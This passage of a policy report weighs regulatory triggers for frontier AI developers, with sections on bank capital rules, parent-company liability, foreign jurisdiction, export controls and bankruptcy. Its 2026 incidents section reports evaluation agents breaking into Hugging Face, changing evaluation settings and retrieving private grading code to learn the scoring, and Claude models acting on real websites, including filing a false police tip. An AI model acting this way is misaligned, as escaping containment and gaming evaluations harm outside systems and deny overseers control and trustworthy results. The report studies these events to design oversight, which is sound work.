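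American law relies more on numbers. The 1991 rules on prompt corrective action put each bank in one of five categories. The first three ratios below measure capital against assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio measures it against unweighted total assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
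| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

A bank moves into a lower capital category if it fails any one ratio. An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit its capital plan, and it faces limits on growth. If it becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take further steps, such as making it sell shares or replace directors. Once it is critically undercapitalised, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless the regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agree that another action would work better. The law requires action at set points, whereas the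 European rules on early intervention mostly leave the decision to the supervisor's judgement.

### How the capital ratios performed

The financial crisis severely tested the American rules. Twenty-five banks failed in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. GAO's 2011 report *Bank Regulation* examined how the rules performed. Since the crisis, regulators have raised some of the ratios and added the one for common equity.

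GAO found that the use of prompt corrective action grew tenfold from 2008 but did not prevent widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that failed after going through the process because of low capital cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were similar to the losses from failed banks that had never gone through it. If the triggers had worked early enough, the banks that went through the process should have caused smaller losses.

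The main reason was that capital is a late signal. A bank that makes bad loans may report healthy capital until it has to recognise its losses, and by then it may be too late to save it. GAO tested other indicators, including asset quality and liquidity, and found that they helped predict failure. They were also better at identifying the banks that failed without ever entering the process. The problem persisted after the crisis: Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements until shortly before it collapsed in 2023.

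But more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. Regulators already had the discretion to act on these early signs of trouble, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days before the bank failed or entered the process.

GAO's figures may make the rules look worse than they were, because banks that raised capital to avoid the thresholds would not appear among the failures. Regulators told GAO that the rules encouraged banks to do this and made closures more orderly. Even so, the record suggests that two simple designs for an AI law could fail. Officials might act too late if the law made them wait for a reliable number, and they might rarely act early if it gave them broad discretion to do so.

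### The incidents and pauses of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

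OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Politicians were discussing it within two days. A 23 July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes Rep. Erin Houchin on a system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week".

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

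On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They later complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, according to Fortune and The Business Times.

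OpenAI also paused some of its own work twice without an order from a regulator. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the second pause.

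### Six candidate triggers

An AI law could use several kinds of evidence as triggers. This evidence appears in different companies within a group, so a regulator that watched only one company would miss some of it.

| Trigger | Company that shows it | Who can see it first | What it should lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment breach | The company running the model | That company, or the owner of a system the model enters | A compulsory halt to the test and an inspection |
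| Critical incident | Any company that holds or runs the model | That company, or a victim | A compulsory inquiry |
| Adverse finding by a verifier | The company under assessment, usually the training company | The verifier | A compulsory deadline to respond, and a power to order corrections |
| Breach of a safety framework | The company that published it | Staff and auditors | Optional action, unless the framework required a halt |
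| Loss of key safety staff | The company that employs them | Managers and departing staff | An optional inspection |
| Too little cash for safeguards | The company that pays for them, or the parent that holds its cash | Finance staff and lenders | A compulsory funding plan |

The 2026 incidents mostly test the triggers based on containment and critical incidents. As far as the public record shows, no trigger based on cash or staff numbers would have warned of the Hugging Face break-in.

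### Containment breaches and critical incidents

A containment breach occurs when a model acts outside the limits its developer set. The company running the test usually has the best evidence in its logs, but a victim or a cloud provider may notice the intrusion first. In a corporate group, the company running the test might be a data-centre affiliate rather than the company that trained the model.

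The rule's wording would strongly affect which incidents count. A rule about models escaping from a closed environment would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might miss Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had left the connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. The rule might also miss the commands that agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, because those agents never left the company's systems. A rule about a model using any computer without the computer owner's permission would cover all three.

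A developer could try to weaken the trigger by giving its models such broad permissions that few of their actions would count as a breach. But it could not give permission on behalf of Hugging Face, which is another reason to base the rule on the owner's consent. The developer might also keep fewer logs, so the law would need to require adequate ones.

A containment breach is a good candidate for compulsory action. Investigators can often establish quickly that a model entered someone else's system, and a short, unnecessary halt does much less harm than a second break-in. The law could require the developer to stop the test, preserve the logs and admit inspectors, and let the regulator decide on any longer restriction. A false tip on a police website probably should not halt a company's research, so smaller cases could require only a report. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language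 to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking in August to add containment language to the act because of the Hugging Face incident.

The bill already has a broader trigger for reporting, the "critical safety incident". Unlike the trigger in California's SB 53, it includes theft of weights or loss of control over a model even if no harm results. It also includes unauthorised access to the weights even if nobody copies them. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term.

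A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. A developer could delay the report by investigating slowly or calling the event a failed test, and weak monitoring would also delay it. If an incident like the Philadelphia tip had been serious enough to count, the 72 hours would have started only when Anthropic noticed it, so a company that took two months to detect an incident could still report it on time.

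Corporate groups add to the delay in reporting because the deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a sister company loses a copy of the weights and says nothing, the developer may have no duty to report. The law could fix this by treating an affiliate's knowledge as the developer's own. It could also treat a long delay in detection as evidence of a safety failure in its own right.

Outsiders have only a weak way to start an inquiry. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. That objection is slightly too strong, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical incident. But officials would have to review only developers' reports. Employees would have no such channel for other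 violations, and the bill does not protect them from dismissal.

ARI's fuller proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would protect whistleblowers by statute and let either their disclosures or a company's incident report prompt a special examination. A law should probably go further and require an inquiry after any credible report of a critical incident, because GAO's findings on the watch lists suggest that officials may wait when acting is optional.

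### Verifiers' findings and safety frameworks

An independent verifier can detect a decline in safeguards before anything goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have verifiers, which would report at least every six months on whether safeguards are adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to submit a supplemental report to the developer and the government. The government could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical incident.

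Suppose a developer receives a supplemental report on 1 March. It must tell the verifier by 8 March what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer must send its response and the opinion to the government by 22 March. If the developer has decided to do nothing and the danger is not imminent, this part of the bill provides no next step. The developer faces a penalty for failing to respond, but not for rejecting the recommendation.

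The bill accounts for such refusals. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Another clause calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it appears in a list about licensing verifiers, so it probably concerns their mistakes rather than the developer's.

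The developer chooses and pays its verifier, so it may look for a lenient one. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence. That threat could also make verifiers too cautious, since flagging a weakness helps protect them if something later goes wrong. A verifier might also struggle to trace a problem across a corporate group, because the developer must give it access to records, staff and systems, but the bill does not impose the same duty on affiliates. If a sister company held the model weights, the verifier might only be able to report that it could not inspect them.

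ARI would have government examiners assess developers from the start, because there is not yet a healthy market of private verifiers. If one developed, the government would eventually assign one of the two verifiers for each kind of risk, making it harder for a developer to choose a friendly one. The government would always judge for itself whether a safety framework is good enough. This approach would give the regulator better evidence for a compulsory deadline, but the government would need to hire many more experts.

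A company's breach of its own safety framework looks like a simpler trigger, because the company has already written the rule. Staff may notice a breach at once, but an outside auditor might not find it until the yearly audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that broke its framework could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

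But this trigger rewards companies that promise less. A developer that commits to stopping a test after any unauthorised internet access is easier to catch breaking its commitment than one that promises "appropriate measures". A developer could also rewrite its framework just before it would otherwise have broken it. The bill requires developers to publish a reason for a major change, but allows them 30 days after the change. Minimum federal requirements would help, and the bill calls for them within 180 days of becoming law. ARI's plan would not let minimum standards fall below the level of safety already set.

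ARI would also require each framework to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment. The developer would have to stop for as long as there was a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. That might be too strict for minor disagreements, but a compulsory halt is easier to defend when the company itself defined the condition in advance.

Such conditions would also help a regulator interpret OpenAI's pauses. If a framework had required a pause whenever a model gained unauthorised internet access, OpenAI would have been complying when it paused in September. A law that treated every voluntary pause as a sign of failure would discourage developers from pausing. It would be better to require developers to report a pause and the reason for it promptly, so that the regulator could investigate the underlying problem.

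### Safety staff and cash

The loss of key safety staff may show that a company is in decline months before an incident. The company that employs them will know first, and in a corporate group that company may be a service company that neither trains nor sells models. Former employees may speak publicly, but outsiders usually can't tell how much their departure matters.

The number of safety staff is easy to manipulate. A company could give product engineers a safety title, or replace experienced staff with beginners. It might also need fewer people because software had taken over some of the work. A regulator would learn more by checking whether the work still gets done. Suppose 20 reviewers can each check 50 suspicious conversations a day, and the company's filters flag 1,000 a day. If eight reviewers leave, 400 conversations a day go unchecked, and after a week the backlog is 2,800. The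 backlog would show the shortfall even if the company gave eight other employees the reviewers' job title without having them review conversations.

Staff losses should allow the regulator to inspect but not compel it to do anything more serious, because employees can also leave over disputes that have little to do with safety. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in a dispute over who should be chief executive. An automatic trigger could have brought the regulator into that dispute and given the staff another way to put pressure on the board.

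A cash trigger can be more precise. It should measure whether the company that pays for the safeguards can keep paying for them, not whether the whole group is profitable. In the earlier example, the training company had $600 million and spent $100 million a month. The law could require it to keep the $96 million for a year of safety work in a separate account, and to submit a funding plan once its total cash fell below $300 million. At its current rate of spending, it would reach that level after three months and then have about two more months to raise money before it had to touch the reserve.

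A company could defeat the cash trigger by borrowing from its parent on the day it reports, or by leaving some safety costs out of the calculation. Requiring daily cash balances and a fixed list of protected safety costs would make both harder. If the parent collects its subsidiaries' cash every night, the regulator would also need access to the parent's accounts. The regulator could require the company to respond to a cash shortage because the figures are harder to dispute, much as a bank must submit a plan when its capital falls too low. But like bank capital ratios, the cash trigger covers only one way of failing.

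### When a risk is imminent

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

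The definition is ambiguous because it refers to a present risk, not present harm. Read literally, it could cover a model that has a material chance today of causing a disaster two years from now, which would let the Secretary of Commerce act quite early. On a narrower reading, the disaster itself must be close.

A court would have good reasons to choose the narrower reading. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to limit a very broad statutory definition, and a court could do the same with "imminent". The rest of the bill also supports this reading. It allows some catastrophic risk if the benefits are greater, and it requires a verifier to alert the Secretary about a model's inadequate safeguards only if they also pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

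The verifier must make that referral within 72 hours of reaching its conclusion. The deadline does not limit how long the verifier takes to investigate or require the Secretary to issue an order. A model that is attacking other companies could do a great deal of damage in three days, so the referral is better suited to a weakness that the verifier finds before an attack. ARI's proposal applies a 72-hour limit to the government instead. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

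The Hugging Face break-in might not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard. The agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, but the Secretary would also have had to find a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The scale of the attack might have supported that finding, especially if OpenAI had continued to run the same agents. If OpenAI had already stopped the test, it could have argued that the activity no longer posed an imminent risk. The outcome might then have depended on whether OpenAI was about to restart it.

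Fathom's objection that the bill acts too late is largely right. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes imminent catastrophic risk as the basis for emergency orders and compulsory referrals, but describes no equivalent for serious weaknesses that are less urgent. The attorney general could take a developer to court for violating its framework. That would not help if the developer followed a framework that met the minimum requirements but no longer suited its models.

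Trahan's revised outline of 19 November 2026 reportedly adds a power to order corrections. How far this resolves Fathom's objection will depend on the wording of the full bill. If the power applies only to the largest developers, it will not cover smaller ones that have no verifier. If it binds only the company that trains the model, it may not cover a parent company that refuses to pay for the correction.

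A useful power to order corrections would begin with a specific finding, such as a growing monitoring backlog or a copy of the weights on an insecure server. The regulator would set a required result and a deadline, and the developer could choose how to achieve the result. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator could restrict the affected model without proving that a catastrophe was close.

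### The case against vague early triggers

Powers to intervene early are attractive partly because they leave room for judgement, but that also makes them easy to misuse. ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer can't prepare for a test that officials haven't described, and it may not be able to tell whether the government is treating it more harshly than a rival with better political connections.

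Some of the dangers that an early trigger would have to cover have no agreed measurements. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. She also cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks as a warning. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. The FRONTIER Act could face a similar delay because it doesn't define "loss of control."

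Leaving the details to the regulator does not fully solve this. Khan argues that an institution that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical knowledge. If the government needs those companies to help write its tests, it may get triggers that they know how to avoid. She wants each change to binding rules to be explained and put to public consultation. That would make the rules more predictable, but also slower to change.

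False alarms could also outnumber real ones. Suppose a regulator makes 72 checks a year, one a month for each of six developers, and a vague trigger wrongly indicates trouble in 5% of them. That produces three or four false alarms a year. If real trouble occurs once every two years and the trigger detects it 90% of the time, about eight in nine alarms will be false. A regulator could tolerate this if each alarm led to a few days of inspection, but not if each led to replacing a company's board or stopping its research for months.

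Intervention can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. If customers and lenders learn that a regulator doubts a developer's future, they may leave, and the developer may run out of money. Keeping early measures confidential would reduce this danger, but a listed company such as Anthropic might have to tell its investors about a serious order. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers might also stop looking for problems.

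Vague rules are also easier to challenge in court. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief nudity or a single swear word could break its rules. An AI developer could make a similar argument if a regulator penalised it for becoming "unsafe" without first explaining what that meant.

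These objections apply more strongly to compulsory or severe action on uncertain evidence than to a power to inspect, demand records or require a plan. GAO's findings also show that precise triggers can come too late, since a bank could meet its capital ratios long after its loans had gone bad. A law could therefore let the regulator inspect on broad grounds, such as an unusual number of people leaving a safety team, but restrict a model only on specific evidence.

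Repeated incidents would justify a firmer response. OpenAI's September pause began 61 days after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and in both cases a model gained access that OpenAI had not intended. A law could require an outside examination after a first serious breach. If a second followed within six months, the law could prohibit similar tests until the examiner had confirmed that the containment worked. The developer would know the consequence in advance, and the regulator would not have to wait for a disaster or decide that one was close.

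## Whether an order can reach foreign and insolvent companies

A regulator with good evidence and a clear power to act may still be unable to control the company that matters. That company may be abroad, bankrupt, or a parent that denies responsibility for its subsidiary.

### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

A parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's conduct just because it owns the shares and chooses the board. Unless a court pierces the corporate veil, which is rare, anyone who wants to hold the parent liable must show what the parent itself did wrong.

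In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had run a chemical plant in Michigan that polluted the soil and groundwater. The federal government sought clean-up costs from the parent under a law that makes the "operator" of a polluting facility liable. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the parent was an operator only if it had itself managed or directed the plant's pollution-related operations, and that controlling the subsidiary was not enough. Directors who sat on both boards would normally count as acting for the subsidiary when making decisions about the plant. But one CPC manager with no post at the subsidiary had played a large part in its environmental compliance, so the Court sent the case back to examine that manager's role.

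An AI parent company's liability could depend on similar details. Suppose the parent's head of security, who has no post at the training company, decides how the training company isolates the machines it uses to test models. If a model then escapes, the decision is evidence against the parent. If a director of both companies made the same decision, the parent could argue that the director was acting for the training company.

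English courts have been more willing to let such claims go ahead. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued over pollution from a copper mine owned by a Zambian company with an English parent. The UK Supreme Court let them sue both companies in England. It held that a parent may owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms, depending on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. A parent that claims in published documents to supervise its subsidiaries may owe this duty even if it fails to supervise them.

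*Okpabi v. Shell* (2021) concerned oil pollution in the Niger Delta. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claims against Shell's parent company, partly because it doubted that group-wide policies could create a duty. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the important question was how far the parent had in fact shared in managing the activity. The *Okpabi* and *Vedanta* rulings both came at an early stage and decided only that the villagers had an arguable case. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability.

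A parent that publishes a safety framework for its whole group and says it enforces the framework therefore takes on some legal risk in England. This risk could discourage good supervision, because a parent that is less involved in its training company's work is harder to sue.

A statute that binds affiliates directly avoids this problem. Liability for past harm requires a victim, and the Zambian villagers spent about four years just establishing that an English court could hear their case. A statute can require a parent to pay for security before anyone is hurt, even if the parent has never been involved in the subsidiary's work. *Bestfoods* does not prevent such a law, because the statute in that case did not mention parent companies.

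### The companies California sued

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the two companies at the top of the group, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and treats them together as "OpenAI". It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

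California did not sue OpenAI OpCo, LLC or OpenAI Holdings, LLC. In a complaint for a ChatGPT user, Tech Justice Law (2025) alleges that OpenAI OpCo developed and sold the version of ChatGPT at issue, while OpenAI Holdings owned the core intellectual property. If that is right, the weights may belong to a company outside California's suit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both of these companies and the two that California sued, along with OpenAI Global, LLC and Sam Altman.

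The most likely basis for suing the Foundation is an agreement it made with Bonta's office when OpenAI restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms the Foundation's right to approve the Group's safety decisions, and lets its Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California can therefore argue, much as the Zambian villagers did against Vedanta, that the Foundation failed in its own duty to supervise. It would not need to pierce the corporate veil to make that argument.

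The strength of that argument may depend on what the committee knew. Not For Private Gain (2026) contends that the Foundation must answer for the incident. It points out that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public record does not show whether anyone told the committee. Its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, so it does use its powers, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. A lawyer from OpenAI OpCo even signed the memorandum on the Foundation's behalf.

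The Group is the more practical target. Because it controls its subsidiaries, a court could order it to make them improve their monitoring, so leaving the subsidiaries out of the suit may do little harm. California has also sued 100 unnamed "Does", which lets it add parties later, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named companies, the penalty would be at most $400,000. The court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, but an injunction would probably matter more than the money. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho expects that the suit could also force out a fuller account of what happened, according to Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues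 OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*.

Investigators can reach more companies in a group than plaintiffs can. In a subpoena about the break-in, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" as six named entities and their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. OpenAI Group PBC is not named, but the reference to parents, subsidiaries and affiliates covers it. Such a definition helps a state collect documents, but it does not make every affiliate liable for what those documents reveal.

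Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit that three other nonprofits joined, takes a different approach to parent companies. It names both the OpenAI Foundation and the Group as defendants, but it names Google LLC without Alphabet, and two SpaceX AI companies without SpaceX. If the nonprofits won an injunction, SpaceX could not lawfully help those two companies defy it, but the order would not be directly against SpaceX, which controls their budgets.

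### Companies abroad

California can establish jurisdiction unusually easily because both OpenAI companies have their headquarters there. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. A regulator dealing with a foreign company has to show that its law applies to the company's conduct, that a local court can hear the case, and that someone can enforce the result.

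A subsidiary's business in the United States does not by itself give American courts power over its foreign parent. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that courts in California could not hear a case against the German carmaker about events in Argentina, even though its subsidiary sold many cars in California. A court can hear a claim that arises from the foreign company's own dealings with the state, so a foreign developer that sold a model directly to Californians would be easier to sue there over that model.

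Congress can give American courts broader jurisdiction over foreign companies than the states can. *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) upheld a federal law that treated certain conduct as consent to the jurisdiction of American courts. An AI statute could probably treat offering a frontier model to Americans as consent, both by the company that sells the model and by the parent that controls it.

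Courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a European fine on an American company is hard to enforce unless the company has money in Europe or chooses to pay. In 2024, for example, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a €30.5 million fine on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority then considered whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

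The EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there, so that officials have a local contact. The requirement doesn't apply to open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

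A representative gives the AI Office an address and some documents, but it may be a small firm with no access to the weights, and the Act's fines for model providers fall on the provider. European law on medical devices is stricter, making the representative liable for defective devices together with the manufacturer if a foreign manufacturer has not met its obligations. A similar rule for AI would make representatives vet their clients more carefully, though many might refuse to represent a frontier developer.

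Brazil went further in a dispute with X in 2024. X had refused to block certain accounts and then closed its Brazilian office. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to name a legal representative in the country, and when it did not, he ordered the service blocked there on 30 August. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, on the ground that Elon Musk controlled both companies. The court collected about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) for X's fines, more than half of it from Starlink. X named a representative, paid the remaining fines and returned on 8 October.

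The threat of losing a market worked in Brazil, as it had when Italy acted against ChatGPT. Brazil also obtained money from Starlink, although X was the company that had broken its orders. But Starlink's parent, SpaceX, did not own X at the time, and Starlink objected that it had to pay another company's fines without a proper hearing. A statute that let regulators reach affiliates' local assets should therefore define in advance what counts as control and give the affiliate a chance to object.

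### When one country forbids what another requires

A foreign company may also be unable to obey an order because its own government forbids it. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting the export of advanced AI technology, including model weights and source code. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or safety. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had met the training threshold by 20 October, but four had met the parameter threshold.

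Exporters would need a licence once the rules became final, and until then they must register exports in advance. Registration applies if a Chinese company assigns or licenses the technology abroad, or if a foreign entity becomes its owner or actual controller. ChinaTalk connects the rule on control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta before the Chinese authorities reversed the sale. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which may include sharing code within a group, according to ChinaTalk. A Chinese parent might therefore have to register before sending weights to its own subsidiary.

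Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with three trillion parameters, keeps the weights private and sells access in Europe. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model and request access to it, including its source code. If the Commission requested the code and the Chinese authorities refused an export licence, the developer would have to break Chinese or EU law, or leave the European market. An order to place the weights with a European custodian could cause the same conflict.

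*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but that a Chinese provider using its own infrastructure abroad could qualify for automatic licensing. A European regulator that wanted the model on an independent company's servers, where inspectors could reach it more easily, might therefore be asking for a transfer that is harder to license. Models whose weights are already public would be exempt.

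China used these controls in a similar dispute in 2020, when it added algorithms to its export list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Any sale that included the technology that made the business valuable then needed Chinese approval. The United States could create the same problem for others by restricting exports of model weights. It introduced such controls on certain weights in January 2025 but rescinded them that May.

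Courts do not always side with their own country's law in such conflicts. American buyers won a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, but a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2021 because Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate their prices. An AI developer could make a similar argument about an export ban. A regulator can reduce the risk of a conflict by ordering the company to stop using a model or delete a local copy, since an export control rarely prevents either. Orders to hand something over are much more likely to conflict with one. If a resolution plan depends on a foreign parent sending weights or code, the regulator needs to get the foreign government's consent before the crisis.

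### Two banking groups that came apart

National borders and company boundaries mattered most when banking groups ran out of money. Lehman Brothers ran its trading as one global business, but its companies failed separately. Silicon Valley Bank's group was much simpler, but its main companies still had three different outcomes.

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers Holdings, the American parent | Filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008; its ordinary creditors recovered less than half of what it owed them |
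| Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the main London company | Entered administration the same day; its ordinary creditors eventually recovered everything, with interest |
| Lehman Brothers Inc., the American broker | Stayed open for a few days with help from the Federal Reserve, sold most of its business to Barclays, then went into liquidation |
| Neuberger Berman, the asset manager | Stayed out of bankruptcy; its managers took control in 2009 |
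| Silicon Valley Bank, the American bank | Regulators closed it on 10 March 2023 and moved its business to a temporary bank; First Citizens bought most of it |
| SVB Financial Group, its parent | Filed for bankruptcy on 17 March 2023 |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK | HSBC bought it for £1 on 13 March 2023 |

Lehman's parent pooled its subsidiaries' cash overnight, and on Monday 15 September it sent none back. The London company's administrators said that about $8 billion had gone to New York before the weekend. The London company turned out to have enough assets to pay its creditors in full, but it had no cash for that day's payments, and its creditors waited years. Barclays took over many of the staff and computer systems in New York, so administrators elsewhere had to negotiate for access to records. If an AI group pooled cash this way, its training company could have enough assets to cover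 its debts and still be unable to pay its security staff on the morning its parent failed.

Silicon Valley Bank UK did better largely because it was easier to separate from its parent. It had been a branch of the American bank until August 2022, when it became a subsidiary with its own capital. This did not prevent a run when the American bank got into trouble, and British customers withdrew almost a third of the subsidiary's deposits in one day. But the Bank of England could still sell it as a going concern over a weekend. The American bank's Cayman Islands branch was not a separate company. The US government's promise to protect every deposit did not cover the branch's customers, and they became ordinary creditors.

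The American parent lost its main business and had about $1.9 billion on deposit at its own bank. It sued the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the bank, to get the money back. The authorities had protected the bank's customers without rescuing the parent or its shareholders.

An AI subsidiary that only resold access to its American parent's model would be harder to sell than the British bank. A buyer could take over the subsidiary's customer contracts within a weekend, but would need a licence from the parent to keep serving the model. If the parent were in bankruptcy, the court would have to approve any licence outside the ordinary course of business.

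### Orders to a bankrupt developer

AI developers have no special resolution regime, so an American developer that failed would probably go through ordinary bankruptcy. Filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and attempts to collect debts. The stay has an exception for governments using their police and regulatory powers, so a regulator could still order the company to disconnect a dangerous model or secure its weights. The regulator could also ask a court to set a fine, but it would have to wait with other creditors to collect.

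The exception is less certain when complying with an order costs money. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a bankrupt man's duty to clean up a waste site had become a debt that bankruptcy could erase, because by then the state was seeking only money from him. An order to keep a monitoring system running is therefore easier to defend than a demand that the company repay the regulator for running it.

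*Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) is more useful to a regulator. A waste-oil company had gone bankrupt with contaminated oil on its sites. Its trustee abandoned one site because the mortgages and the cost of disposing of the oil made it a net burden, then removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. The Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A regulator could make the same argument against a trustee who wanted to stop guarding a server holding model weights, but only if a law already required the guarding.

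US bankruptcy law also limits the choice of trigger. The government generally may not revoke a company's licence solely because the company is bankrupt or insolvent, or has failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can erase. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court stopped the Federal Communications Commission from cancelling a bankrupt company's radio licences for missed payments. If the United States licensed frontier developers, a trigger based on weak safeguards would be less likely to conflict with this rule than one based on insolvency. Congress could also write an exception to the rule.

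The weights may be a bankrupt developer's most valuable asset, and a court can approve their sale free of most earlier claims. Suppose creditors are owed $3 billion. One bidder offers $2 billion but has no security team, and another offers $1.6 billion and promises round-the-clock protection. Neither bid would repay the creditors in full, so they have good reason to prefer the higher one despite its weaker security. The estate could also try to license copies to several buyers, which would raise more money but create more places to steal the model from.

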